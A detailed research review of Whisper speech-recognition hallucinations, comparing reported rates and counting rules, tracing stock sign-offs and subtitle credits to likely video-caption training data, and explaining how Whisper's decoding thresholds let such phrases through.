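### Why the rates differ so much

Wang and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 99.97% for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, which means it returned an empty transcript for only three of the 8,732 clips. Barański and colleagues report 40.3% for the same model. The rates differ because the two studies used different clips and counted hallucinations differently. Several teams have used UrbanSound8K, so the effect of the counting rules can be examined separately by comparing their results.

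Wang and colleagues counted any transcript that was not empty, even a lone full stop. Shankar and colleagues counted the same outputs before and after running them through the normaliser that OpenAI published with Whisper, which removes formatting differences so that researchers can compare texts. It deletes punctuation, bracketed labels such as "[Music]" and hesitation sounds such as "um". Large-v3 wrote something on 98.00% of the clips before this step, and 89.18% still had text afterwards. So about 770 clips, or 9% of the collection, counted as hallucinations under one rule and as correct silence under the other.

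The two figures differ only in the counting rule, so comparing them gives the cleanest measurement of its effect. Nearly nine in ten city-noise clips still produced words, so full stops are not the main reason for the high rates there. The rule matters more on Zolkepli's silent clips, where more than a third of large-v3's outputs contained no words.

Both teams counted any text, so the small difference between 99.97% and 98.00% must have another cause. They may have used different software versions. Their word error rates for the unmodified model on LibriSpeech also differ slightly, at 2.12% for Wang and colleagues and 1.91% for Shankar and colleagues, so the two set-ups were not identical.

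Other teams count only what is left after a filter has removed doubtful transcripts. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, the software discards a transcript if the no-speech probability is above 0.6. Text remained for 76.08% of the UrbanSound8K clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, also used a limit of 0.6 but added a second condition. They treated a clip as correctly rejected only if the average log probability of the text was below −1 as well, which corresponds to a typical token probability of less than about 37%. Their rate was 95.2%. (Another table in their paper gives 95.98% for the same test, without an explanation.)

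Suppose Whisper writes "so" over a jackhammer with a no-speech probability of 0.8 and an average log probability of −0.4. Under the first rule, the software discards the text and the clip does not count. Under the rule of Aparin and colleagues, the clip counts as a hallucination because the average log probability is high enough. If the two set-ups were otherwise the same, about 1,670 clips would count under the second rule but not the first. Aparin and colleagues also do not check the text itself, so a full stop or even an empty transcript counts if its two scores pass.

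The effect is much larger for Whisper small, one of the original models. Its rate on UrbanSound8K is 12.33% under the first rule and 67.0% under the second. The model often writes text over city noise while assigning a high no-speech probability, so the first figure alone understates how often it hallucinates.

The table lists the rates for large-v3. If a rule doesn't mention a filter or threshold, the researchers either counted the text without one or do not describe one as part of the count.

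| Clips | What counts as a hallucination | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301,317 speechless files of many kinds | words, after the removal of loops and symbol-only outputs; English set in advance | 40.3% | Barański and colleagues |
| UrbanSound8K: 8,732 clips of city noise, up to 4 seconds | any text, even a full stop | 99.97% | Wang and colleagues |
| UrbanSound8K | any text, even a full stop | 98.00% | Shankar and colleagues |
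| UrbanSound8K | text that remains after normalisation | 89.18% | Shankar and colleagues |
| UrbanSound8K | scores that pass Whisper's two thresholds, whatever the text | 95.2% | Aparin and colleagues |
| UrbanSound8K | any text left by the no-speech filter | 76.08% | *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* |
| ESC-50: 800 clips of environmental sounds | any text left by the no-speech filter | 44.25% | the same paper |
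| FSD50K: 8,621 clips without speech, vocals or music | any text left by the no-speech filter | 21.35% | the same paper |
| FSD50K: 9,127 clips without speech, music or human sounds | scores that pass the two thresholds | 73.6% | Aparin and colleagues |
| WHAM!: 8,000 noise recordings | scores that pass the two thresholds | 92.0% | Aparin and colleagues |
| MUSAN: 930 noise recordings | scores that pass the two thresholds | 63.1% | Aparin and colleagues |
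| 42 clips of room tone | words / any text | 61.9% / 100% | Zolkepli |
| 600 pieces of music, some perhaps with singing | words / any text | 97.0% / 100% | Zolkepli |
| FSD50K: 1,168 clips checked for voices | words / any text | 89.9% / 100% | Zolkepli |

The choice of clips can affect the rate even more than the rule does. With the same no-speech filter settings, the rate ranges from 21.35% on FSD50K to 76.08% on UrbanSound8K. The FSD50K figure should be treated with some caution, because the paper also gives exactly 21.35% for Whisper small, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. But the rates Aparin and colleagues measured also vary widely, from 63.1% on MUSAN noise to 95.2% on UrbanSound8K.

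Which sounds cause the most hallucinations depends on the model. Aparin and colleagues found that large-v3 had a higher rate on WHAM! than on MUSAN, but Whisper small had 66.9% on WHAM! and 79.2% on MUSAN. Large-v3 hallucinated less than small on MUSAN and more on WHAM!, so a test on a single collection cannot show which model hallucinates more overall.

Barański and colleagues dropped symbol-only outputs, but this alone is unlikely to explain why their rate was so far below the others. The normaliser lowered the rate on UrbanSound8K by only nine points, to 89.18%. The mixture of sounds and clip lengths probably explains much of the remaining difference, and the software may explain some. Their 40.3% applies to that particular collection, and the rate at which Whisper writes text during pauses in telephone calls could be very different.

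Zolkepli is right that a model's published rate means little without its counting rule, especially if someone compares rates from different papers and credits the difference to a better model. He also says that the choice of rule can change the rate on one set of clips more than tenfold. The figures for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K do not show this, since the highest is only about 1.3 times the lowest. For Whisper small, the rates under the two threshold rules differ fivefold.

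### From counts to causes

Wang and colleagues indirectly tested whether Whisper's high rates came from faint speech in the clips, or from noises that any recogniser would mistake for speech. They ran a second program, Conformer-CTC-Large, on UrbanSound8K, and it wrote text on 13.52% of the clips, compared with 99.97% for Whisper. If such sounds explained Whisper's output, the second program should have written text on far more clips.

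For each short slice of sound, Conformer-CTC outputs either a piece of text or a blank, and the software then joins the pieces. It can therefore produce no text by outputting only blanks. Unlike Whisper, it has no decoder that continues a sentence from the words already written. This design may well be why it did so much better, but its makers also trained it on different data, so the comparison cannot show whether the decoder or Whisper's training captions made the difference.

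A theory based only on sign-offs does not easily explain the many clips that Whisper transcribed as "so". A decoder that fell back on typical text could be expected to start with "so", but it should then continue for dozens of words. Wang and colleagues found that only 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens. Whisper usually wrote a word or two and stopped, which suggests that it detected how little there was to transcribe. Badly timed captions could also have trained it to write a stray "so" over noise, if they put the first word of a sentence in the segment before the one in which the speaker said it. The counts are compatible with both explanations.

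How often Whisper writes a phrase may also differ widely from how often the phrase appears in the training data. Suppose that for each of 100 similar clips, Whisper gives "thank you" a probability of 30% as the complete transcript, "thanks for watching" 25%, and every other transcript less. A decoder that looks for the most likely transcript will write "thank you" 100 times and never write "thanks for watching", despite their similar probabilities. When Barański and colleagues report that one phrase is more than twice as common as another, they are counting how often each came out on top. The two phrases could have appeared in quite different proportions in the training captions.

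A large collection of outputs can show that Whisper strongly associates speechless audio with certain phrases, but not how it learned the association. Suppose one model learned "thanks for watching" from uploaders who typed the line over closing music, and another learned it from presenters who said it aloud just before the music. Both could write it for every silent clip in a test, and their hallucination rates would be identical.

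## Tracing the phrases to video captions and subtitle credits

Some of Whisper's stock phrases contain names, dates or web addresses that people can use to look for where the phrases came from. OpenAI has never published the training data and has disclosed little about it.

### What is known about the data

Radford and colleagues describe the source of the original training data only as audio "paired with transcripts on the Internet". They say the audio came mostly from English-centric parts of the internet, but they do not list websites, channels or file types. They come closest to naming a source when they discuss testing Whisper on TED-LIUM 3, a collection of TED talks. Before the test, they removed matching transcripts from the training data because they thought an overlap was likely, so they presumably expected to have collected some TED talks.

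The filters applied to Whisper's training data may have made subtitle credits more common in it. The rules for removing machine-made transcripts raised the share of files made by human subtitlers, who might leave a credit. Suppose half the collected files were machine-made and one in ten of the others had a credit. Removing all the machine-made files would double the share of files with a credit, from 5% to 10%.

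If a thousand music videos each had a caption file containing only "Thanks for watching", the removal of near-duplicate transcripts should have eliminated nearly all of those files. Transcripts of films that shared only a subtitle credit would have remained, so if the step worked well, most of the stray lines left in the training data were in longer transcripts.

OpenAI also used one program to identify the language of the audio and another to identify the language of the transcript. If the languages differed, OpenAI dropped the pair unless the transcript was in English. It kept pairs with English transcripts as examples of translation into English.

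OpenAI has disclosed even less about large-v3. The model's Hugging Face page, partly copied from OpenAI's documentation, gives only the number of hours with each kind of transcript. At least 320,000 of the 1 million hours with found captions must be new, since the original dataset had 680,000, but the page does not give their source. According to the page, Whisper may write unspoken text because OpenAI trained it on "large-scale noisy data", but there is no mention of credits or silence.

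### What the speaker names show

During development, Whisper invented speaker names, which is the only documented case of it learning from captions to write words that nobody had said. It could write subtitle credits for the same kind of reason. In both cases, the caption contains information that the model can't get from the audio, and training penalises the model for leaving it out.

But the guessed names were plausible and almost always wrong, so Whisper had learned that a name belonged there and supplied a likely one, rather than just copying names from the right transcripts. It could invent a subtitler's name in the same way, so a name in a single hallucinated credit is weak evidence that the person exists.

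Whisper can also build a new sentence on a familiar pattern. In *Whisper API hallucinating on empty sections*, one user reports a transcript that repeated "Click now for my last video about ChatGPT-3" four times. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the first Whisper models, and large-v2 used the same training data as those models. If one of these models produced the line, it cannot have copied it from a training caption. It may have taken the name from the user's recording or a text prompt and put it into a sentence typical of online videos. However, the user does not say which version produced the line, and large-v3 is recent enough that its training data could include the name.

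A credit is better evidence if it refers to a real organisation, or if many people get the same unusual name from unrelated recordings.

### Credits in different languages

Most of the known credits come from users' complaints, which often leave out the model version and settings. Healy quotes several from a discussion of silence in Arabic transcription on OpenAI's Whisper repository. In a Hacker News conversation about that discussion, reproduced on frontpage, one commenter reports usually getting a Czech credit when transcribing music. Chinese and Russian examples appear in *在长时间视频中,字幕出现无中生有的私货。* (roughly, "In long videos, the subtitles contain additions that come from nowhere"), a complaint about a separate program that uses Whisper. The table combines these with other users' reports.

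| Language | Hallucinated text, in English | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|
| English | "Subtitles made by the community of Amara.org" | a subtitling service |
| English | "Transcription by CastingWords" | a transcription company |
| German | "Subtitling by ZDF for funk, 2017" | a public broadcaster and a publicly funded online network |
| Arabic | "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" | a translator, not identified |
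| Czech | "Subtitles made by JohnyX" | apparently a pseudonym |
| Russian | "Subtitles made by DimaTorzok" | apparently a pseudonym |
| Chinese | "Subtitle volunteer Yang Qianqian" | a volunteer, not identified |
| Chinese | a request to like, subscribe, share and donate in support of "Mingjing" and "Diandian" | apparently a media outlet and one of its programmes |

The source of the German credit is the best documented. According to funk's press page, which a commenter quotes in the Hacker News conversation, the network started in October 2016 and makes online videos, which is consistent with a credit dated 2017. One user found a similar line, "Untertitel im Auftrag des ZDF, 2017" ("Subtitles commissioned by ZDF, 2017"), at the end of a maths video that funk published that year. When the same user gave Whisper 23 seconds of digital silence with the language set to German, it produced that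 line.

This links the output on pure silence to a real caption at the end of a video. It does not show that OpenAI had that particular video, since the same credit could appear on many others. The date also doesn't mean that all the relevant videos came from 2017, since a decoder that always picks the most likely year would write 2017 every time even if that year were only slightly more common.

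Silence in German audio does not always produce this credit. Healy quotes another user who gets "Vielen Dank" ("Thank you very much") instead. People are probably more likely to report a stranger's name than a polite phrase, so complaints will make credits look more common than they are. When Barański and colleagues systematically collected outputs in English, "thank you" was the most frequent.

The Amara credit also names a real service and can mislead people. In the OpenAI forum thread *Subtitles created by amara.org, QTSS etc*, one participant initially thought a user needed help with another company's product and suggested contacting that company. The user had to explain that the text came from Whisper. Someone who received only the finished transcript could easily believe that Amara's volunteers had written it.

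The individual names are harder to trace. Neither Healy nor the users he quotes say who Nancy Qunqar (also spelled Qanqar) is. Commenters on Hacker News suggest that Whisper learned such credits from unofficial film subtitles, in which a translator's name often appears during the closing titles. A commenter on the Chinese complaint states that the training data included fan-made subtitles and that the audio was silent where the groups' names appeared. Both explanations are plausible, but none of the commenters had access to the data, so their agreement adds little evidence.

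### The problem of translated subtitles

The Arabic credit is hard to explain. Subtitles translated into Arabic normally accompany a film in another language, so OpenAI's language check should have rejected them, along with Chinese fan subtitles on Japanese programmes. The check exempted English translations, so the credits of volunteers who translate into English could easily enter the data.

The check could have mistaken other speech for Arabic, since it let in thousands of hours of English speech labelled as Welsh. Or someone may have added the translated subtitles to a dubbed version of the film, in which case the languages would match even if the subtitles did not follow the dubbing exactly.

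Alternatively, OpenAI may have checked the language of each thirty-second segment separately. For an English film with Arabic subtitles, the check would reject the dialogue. But the closing music has no speech to identify, so the detector might guess any language. If it guessed Arabic, the segment with the translator's credit would stay in the data. A hundred films could contribute dozens of credits and almost no dialogue, which would make the translator's name very prominent in the Arabic training data.

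Radford and colleagues describe the language check before the step that cuts the audio into segments, which suggests that they checked whole files, though they do not say so. The segment explanation is therefore speculative, but it shows how a filter meant to remove bad captions could have concentrated them on music and silence.

### Whether the captions were over silence

Subtitlers are more likely to add a credit when nobody is talking, because dialogue otherwise takes up the space. The opening music and closing titles are convenient places. This fits the report from the Indonesian user in the OpenAI thread, who finds "sub by" and a name in empty sections at the beginning or end of recordings.

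One user's transcripts of BBC classical music programmes provide more specific evidence. During the music, Whisper wrote strings such as "StSq2 2.60" and "FCSp4 3.20". The user eventually recognised the notation from figure skating judges' score sheets, where StSq means step sequence, FCSp means flying camel spin, and the numbers are difficulty levels and scores.

Skaters often perform to classical music, and commentators do not read out these codes. The most likely explanation is that Whisper's training data included skating videos with scores in the captions, and that the model learned to associate the codes with the music. Skating codes are rare in ordinary text, so Whisper must have been responding to something in the sound rather than falling back on common phrases.

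These examples come from one user, and OpenAI has not confirmed that it trained Whisper on skating videos. The captions might also have overlapped with some commentary. But a subtitler's name could accompany any sort of audio, so the match between an unusual kind of text and the music that goes with it is better evidence of where the captions appeared than a credit alone.

A Russian example seems at first not to fit this pattern. A commenter in the Chinese complaint reports that a credit such as DimaTorzok's appeared after almost every two lines of Russian subtitles. If most of the video contained speech, the credits were not confined to a silent ending. Whisper might have written them during short pauses in the dialogue, or the software might have sent it many short clips without speech. Without the recording, we can't tell which happened, or whether Whisper wrote credits in place of words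 that people were saying.

### Twenty minutes of sign-offs

The GDELT Project's test on the Amharic news broadcast is more detailed because it includes timestamped transcripts. GDELT had been comparing speech recognisers for the Internet Archive's collection of television news.

The original large model first wrote a request to share the video and subscribe at 9 minutes 58 seconds. From there until 29 minutes 52 seconds, the published transcript contains 43 lines. One is "Thank you for watching!" The other 42 begin "I hope you enjoyed this video", and 39 of those are identical requests to subscribe to the channel.

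In the published output from large-v3, the sign-offs start at about 23 minutes and have different wording. The transcript first contains an invitation to leave questions in the comments, then a goodbye until the next video, and finally "I hope you enjoyed this video" nine times in 30 seconds. GDELT concludes that OpenAI had made no effort to fix even this very visible error.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows. Large-v3 still had the problem, but one broadcast cannot show whether it occurred less often overall, and OpenAI may have tried a remedy that did not work. The two models also do not provide independent evidence, since large-v3 was trained mostly on transcripts produced by large-v2, a further-trained version of the original large model.

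Twenty minutes is also far too long for closing music. That part of a news programme is normally mostly speech, although GDELT does not describe what was audible at each point. If people were talking, Whisper wrote sign-offs over speech it could not transcribe. That would be better explained by Whisper falling back on common phrases than by captions having taught it to write sign-offs specifically on silence.

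Whisper wrote English for an Amharic broadcast, so either the user had asked for a translation or the software had misidentified the language. The output may have come from OpenAI's translation data, which paired foreign speech with English captions. If the only English caption on some foreign-language videos was a request to subscribe, the model could have learned to output that request for foreign speech. OpenAI has not reported how common such captions were.

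The 43 lines should not count as 43 separate confirmations of any of these explanations. Most start exactly 30 seconds after the previous one, about one per window. Whisper's software can give the decoder the previous window's text as context, which makes another sign-off more likely after the first. GDELT does not give its settings, but one error early in the recording might have led to many of the later lines.

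These sentences are also weaker evidence of mismatched captions than the subtitle credits are, because presenters often say them aloud. The test makes it very likely that Whisper learned from online videos, but the mistake could come from how the model uses what it learned, even if the original captions were correct.

### Whether the videos came from YouTube

GDELT attributes the sign-offs to YouTube, and a participant in the OpenAI thread describes Whisper's training on YouTube as "pretty much known". Neither provides a record of the training data. The wording of the sign-offs suggests a platform where viewers subscribe to channels and leave comments, and YouTube is an obvious candidate.

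The German credit offers some further support. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion says most of funk's videos are on YouTube without geographical restrictions, and another says German public television's media library is blocked outside the country. A company collecting videos from the United States would therefore have found YouTube convenient. But funk also publishes on other platforms, and people can copy videos together with their captions.

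Even if most of the sign-offs came from YouTube, the subtitle and transcript credits might have come from elsewhere. Fans often distribute film subtitles as separate files, which anyone can pair with a copy of the film. A credit to CastingWords could come from a podcast or a recorded lecture whose owner had paid for a transcript.

The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos and had trained its language model GPT-4 on the transcripts. In the process it described, Whisper could already transcribe speech, so the report is not proof that Whisper itself learned from YouTube, although people sometimes cite it as such. To train the original Whisper, OpenAI needed videos that already had captions, preferably written by people.

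The report makes it more plausible that OpenAI had YouTube captions, since a company willing and able to collect the audio on that scale could probably have collected the captions too. OpenAI has not disclosed the source of the audio that large-v2 transcribed to train large-v3. If that audio included YouTube videos, OpenAI both transcribed them with Whisper and trained Whisper on them.

### How to count the captions

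Researchers can test the theory without OpenAI's files by using open datasets, such as YODAS, which contains audio and captions from YouTube, or the collection that Ngo and colleagues assembled for OLMoASR. Ngo and colleagues do not report how many credits or sign-offs appear on speechless audio.

To get that number, a researcher could search the captions for lines such as "Amara.org" and "Thanks for watching", extract the audio at those times, and use a voice activity detector to check whether anyone was speaking. People would need to listen to a sample, because detectors make mistakes and caption times can be slightly wrong. The researcher should also search the captions before applying OLMoASR's filters, which might remove those lines.

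The test of the theory is what share of all captions on speechless audio are credits or sign-offs, and whether the most common ones are the phrases that Whisper writes. Knowing what share of credits appear over silence would not be enough. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a dataset contains 10,000 Amara credits and 9,000 of them have no speech underneath. That 90% would confirm that subtitlers usually put credits in gaps in the speech. But if the dataset has 3 million captions over speechless audio, those 9,000 credits are only 0.3% of them, and a model trained on the data should rarely write one when the audio is silent. If there are only 30,000 such captions, the credits make up 30%, and the model could easily learn to write them.

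## Recordings from real use

Tests on clips without speech can't show how often Whisper invents text in interviews or meetings, where silence comes only in the gaps between speech. They also can't show whether it still writes sign-offs in such recordings.

### Interviews from AphasiaBank

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this kind. It used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who do not. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to speak. The participants talk about their lives, describe pictures and retell stories such as Cinderella. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues cut nearly 40 hours of English from 437 participants into 13,140 segments, each roughly a sentence long and ten seconds on average. They sent the segments to OpenAI's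 hosted version of Whisper in April 2023 and again in May.

The researchers compared each segment's two transcripts and flagged the segment as a possible hallucination if the transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the person had said. In one segment, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In the April run, Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in the May run it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. After checking the flagged segments by hand, the researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%.

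Some of those segments failed in only one run. Of the 26,280 transcripts from both runs, 312 contained a hallucination, so the rate for a single run was about 1.2%. If each ten-second segment failed independently at that rate, a twenty-minute interview would have about a three-in-four chance of at least one invented passage.

The method is badly suited to finding stock phrases. If Whisper added "Thanks for watching" after the same segment in both runs and transcribed the rest consistently, the transcripts would match and the segment would not become a candidate. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that they missed identical hallucinations and that their count is probably too low. Sign-offs are probably among the hallucinations they missed most often, because Whisper repeats them so readily.

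### Stories, sign-offs and web addresses

Even so, some video language appeared. After "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" It ended another part of the story with "Thanks for watching and Electric Unicorn." After a remark about an acquaintance, it added a sentence addressed to "You guys at home". It also added instructions to visit SnowBibbleDog.com or the website of FEMA, the American disaster agency.

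Koenecke and colleagues put such texts in a category they call false authority, which made up 8% (about 25) of the 312 hallucinated transcripts. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and invented names, relationships or illnesses appeared in 13%. At least one of these three harmful categories applied to 38% of the hallucinated transcripts.

Most of the published examples continue what the speaker was saying, as the butter and egg wash do. One would expect this, because the decoder predicts the next token from the words already written. After half a sentence about Cinderella, more of the story is a likely continuation. On a silent clip, the decoder has no such sentence to extend, so what it learned to associate with silence should matter more.

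Subtitle credits also turn up in transcripts of real conversations. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts of complete conversations. One of the four ended with "Untertitel von" ("Subtitles by") and a name. In another, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper inserted a line about "my wife, whom I loved so much". The study found no pattern in when such sentences appeared.

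Invented sentences can do harm if nobody compares the transcript with the recording. According to Healthcare Brew (2024), they could misrepresent patients with irregular speech and lead to inaccurate assessment records. Koenecke and colleagues raise similar concerns about court hearings and prison telephone calls, where a transcript could attribute a violent statement to someone who never made it.

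### Whether pauses cause the invented text

Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. They suspected that it invents text when background noise fills a pause. A voice activity detector classed 41% of the aphasia audio as non-vocal, and 15% of the control group's.

These recordings add evidence that speechless clips can't provide, because the pauses were natural and came between real words. But the direct link between pauses and hallucinations is weak. In the aphasia group, the non-vocal share averaged 42.4% in segments with hallucinations and 40.6% in the others. In the control group, the averages were 16.2% and 15.4%.

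The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a hallucination when the others stay the same. Its coefficients imply that raising the non-vocal share from 15% to 41%, the whole difference between the two groups, would increase the odds by about 28%, while ten extra spoken words would increase them by about 75%. A longer segment may give Whisper more opportunities to make mistakes.

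In further regressions on matched groups of speakers, the non-vocal share had no statistically clear effect, although the number of non-vocal seconds did. When Koenecke and colleagues compared segments with similar speaking speeds and non-vocal shares, the aphasia group still had more hallucinations, so pauses can't account for all of the difference. Unclear speech is another possible cause, but it may be hard to separate from pauses because the detector can class very weak speech as non-vocal.

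Padding also complicates the comparison. The control segments averaged 7.8 seconds, including 1.3 seconds of non-vocal sound, and the aphasia segments averaged 15.5 seconds, including 6.8 seconds of non-vocal sound. If OpenAI's service padded each segment to thirty seconds, as the published software does, a typical control window contained about 23.5 seconds without speech and a typical aphasia window about 21.3. The control group would then have had slightly more silence per window but fewer hallucinations, so the total amount of silence is a poor explanation for the difference. The breaths and room noise in a real pause could still affect Whisper differently from the zeros used as padding.

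### Later runs and other companies

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. Some of the decline was probably due to chance, because the researchers had chosen segments that had failed at least once. But the totals imply that 125 of the 187 had failed in both April and May, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the decline. The researchers attribute it to updates OpenAI made in late November, but did not establish which change was responsible.

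They also reran 250 random segments from the full set and found one new hallucination. At the earlier rate, a sample of that size would contain only three or four, too few to measure precisely how much Whisper had improved.

Koenecke and colleagues tried the 187 segments on two Google products and services from Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and none produced a comparable hallucination. A recogniser could therefore process the recordings without inventing sentences. But the researchers had selected segments on which Whisper failed, so the result doesn't show that the other services never hallucinate. A fair comparison would also include segments on which each of the others failed. The researchers nevertheless concluded that hallucination was, at the time, a problem specific to OpenAI.

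### Searching seven speech collections

Zolkepli searched for failures on a larger scale in 2026, using large-v3. He ran it on 8,000 clips from each of seven collections and kept a clip if it showed either of two signs:

- the transcript contained the same token at least six times in a row;
- the transcript contained words, but a voice activity detector found no speech in the clip.

| Collection | Contents | Clips kept | Share of 8,000 |
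|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 4,376 | 54.70% |
| AMI | meetings recorded by distant microphones | 235 | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 33 | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | company conference calls | 31 | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | clean audio with unreliable transcripts | 9 | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | parliamentary speeches | 4 | 0.05% |
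| People's Speech, "clean" part | curated read speech | 1 | 0.01% |

AudioSet and GigaSpeech both draw on YouTube, but their yields differ by a factor of more than 130. Zolkepli attributes the gap to how the recordings were cut into clips. GigaSpeech's clips are cut to fit the speech, which removes most of the music and silence where Whisper would otherwise write text.

The second sign makes this result partly inevitable, because a clip with detectable speech can't meet it. Apart from loops, the yield is the share of clips with no detected speech multiplied by the share of those clips on which Whisper writes words. If Whisper wrote words on every such clip, a collection in which half the clips had no detected speech would yield 50%, and one in which 0.4% had none would yield 0.4%. Zolkepli does not report how many clips had no detected speech, so the yields can't be converted into hallucination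 rates.

Researchers built AudioSet to represent many kinds of sound, such as engines and animals, and GigaSpeech to train speech recognisers. So AudioSet would probably lead to more invented text even if both collections were split into segments the same way.

The search also misses the kind of error that Koenecke and colleagues studied. If someone talks about Cinderella and Whisper adds an invented sentence, the program discards the clip because the detector finds speech and the transcript has no loop. Zolkepli designed it this way because a program that flagged every disagreement with a reference transcript would also collect ordinary recognition errors. Human listeners can tell the two apart, and *Dataset Card for HALAS* describes a collection where people marked the invented passages in transcripts of Earnings-22 calls. The 0.39% for those calls therefore doesn't estimate how often Whisper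 invents text in them.

### The same failure in three versions

Large-v3 wrote words on almost all of Zolkepli's 4,421 real clips without detected speech (he gives 100% in one place and 99.9% in another). This is unsurprising, because he had used large-v3 alone to find the clips in the seven collections. The results for the other versions are more informative. Large-v2 and turbo also wrote words on essentially all the clips, but turbo looped on only 17.2% of those that Zolkepli had collected because large-v3 looped on them. Whatever makes Whisper write over speechless audio is apparently common to the three versions, while the clips that cause loops depend more on the particular model. The versions share much of their training history, so this fits a cause in the captions, but it also fits a cause in their shared design.

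The wording fits the captions account a little better. Exact matches with Zolkepli's phrase list made up 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on these clips, whereas only 8% of the hallucinated AphasiaBank transcripts contained sign-offs, web addresses or similar language. The two figures are based on different definitions, and the AphasiaBank method undercounts repeated phrases, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, a higher share on these clips is what one would expect if Whisper had learned to attach stock phrases to audio without speech.

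### Newer transcription models

According to its developer guide, OpenAI will shut down its hosted version of Whisper and the GPT-4o transcription models that followed it on 26 February 2027, and it recommends a newer model, gpt-transcribe. Whisper's downloadable versions are still widely used, and Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month from Hugging Face.

No outside researchers appear to have published a hallucination rate on silence for OpenAI's later transcription models, so the available figures are OpenAI's own. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) describes an internal test with background noise and with speech broken up by silence. A new version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than "Whisper v2" and about 70% fewer than earlier GPT-4o transcription models. If Whisper produced 100 hallucinations, the earlier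 GPT-4o models would have produced about 33 and the new one about 10. OpenAI did not publish the counts or the clips, so these ratios can't be compared with the laboratory rates.

Even less is known about gpt-transcribe. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advises developers to test how their applications handle empty audio and to check that the model does not insert suggested keywords that nobody said, but it gives no results for either test. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports an outside test that put the model's word error rate at 3.31%, but word error rate is a poor measure of how a model handles silence.

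The closest independent evidence concerns speech with small amounts of added noise. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers, including large-v3 and GPT-4o Transcribe. They inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between stretches of speech. For English conversation, the average word error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6%, although the bursts added no more than two seconds of noise. A few recognisers that wrote very long transcripts could have caused much of this rise, so the average does not show how GPT-4o Transcribe performed.

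Tay and colleagues report separate results for utterances of fewer than six words, using a hallucination error rate that measures errors of meaning. In English, GPT-4o Transcribe scored 20.5% and large-v3 scored 21.4%. GPT-4o Transcribe did worse than large-v3 on short Japanese utterances (21.9% against 9.4%) and on English recordings that stopped in the middle of a sentence (12.4% against 7.7%). These results concern speech, so they don't contradict OpenAI's claim about silence, but they show that the newer model was not more reliable in every difficult case.

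Newer models may also take invented text from their prompts. In *Transcription model gpt-4o-mini-transcribe prompt leakage*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the model often outputs the last sentence of its prompt when it receives breathing, background noise or a long pause. The report is anecdotal, as it gives no rate and no published set of recordings. Stray captions in the training data would not be needed to explain a sentence copied from the prompt.

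Video phrases have also appeared in the output of models from other companies. *HalluAudio* (2026) includes an example in which models that answer questions about audio were given white noise and asked what the speaker said. Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!", and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal answered "and subscribe for more videos!" OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio-Preview invented a sentence about the cost of higher education. The question implied that somebody had spoken, which may have made all three more likely to invent speech.

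In *MECAT* (2025), MiMo-Audio's output described a man saying "Thank you" in one of two silent segments, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly detected no speech in either. A few examples can't show how often any of these models makes this error, but they make it doubtful that the problem is still specific to OpenAI's models. The sign-offs suggest that other developers also trained on captions from online videos or on Whisper's transcripts.

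## How decoding settings and filters let the phrases through

Whisper's networks output only probabilities. Separate software selects the tokens, determines when to retry and discards some transcripts, so a sign-off reaches the user only if it passes every check. OpenAI has published this software but not the training data.

### The transcription loop

The code that OpenAI (2022) released with the first models processes a recording as follows:

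1. If the user hasn't named the language, the software detects it from the first thirty seconds and uses it for the whole recording.
2. For each window, the software records the no-speech probability.
3. The decoder writes a transcript at temperature 0 (no randomness).
4. If the average log probability is below −1 or the text is too repetitive, the software decodes the window again at temperature 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0. It stops at the first transcript that passes both tests, or keeps the last one if none passes.
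5. The software drops the text if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1.
6. Otherwise it keeps the text and gives it to the decoder as context for the next window, unless the final temperature was above 0.5.

When the user leaves the language unset, the software first chooses one by comparing only the language tokens. It can't choose the no-speech token, so it assigns a language even to silence. When a recording opens with music, the software guesses the language from the music. If it guessed German, for example, the transcript of an English meeting could end up with a German subtitle credit.

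To measure repetition, the software compresses the text and divides the original length by the compressed length. Repetitive text compresses well, so a ratio above 2.4 counts as a failure. "Thanks for watching!" scores about 0.7. Three copies score about 2.0, and a fourth pushes the ratio over the limit. The software checks each window separately, so the transcript of GDELT's Amharic broadcast, with roughly one sign-off per window for twenty minutes, could have passed every time.

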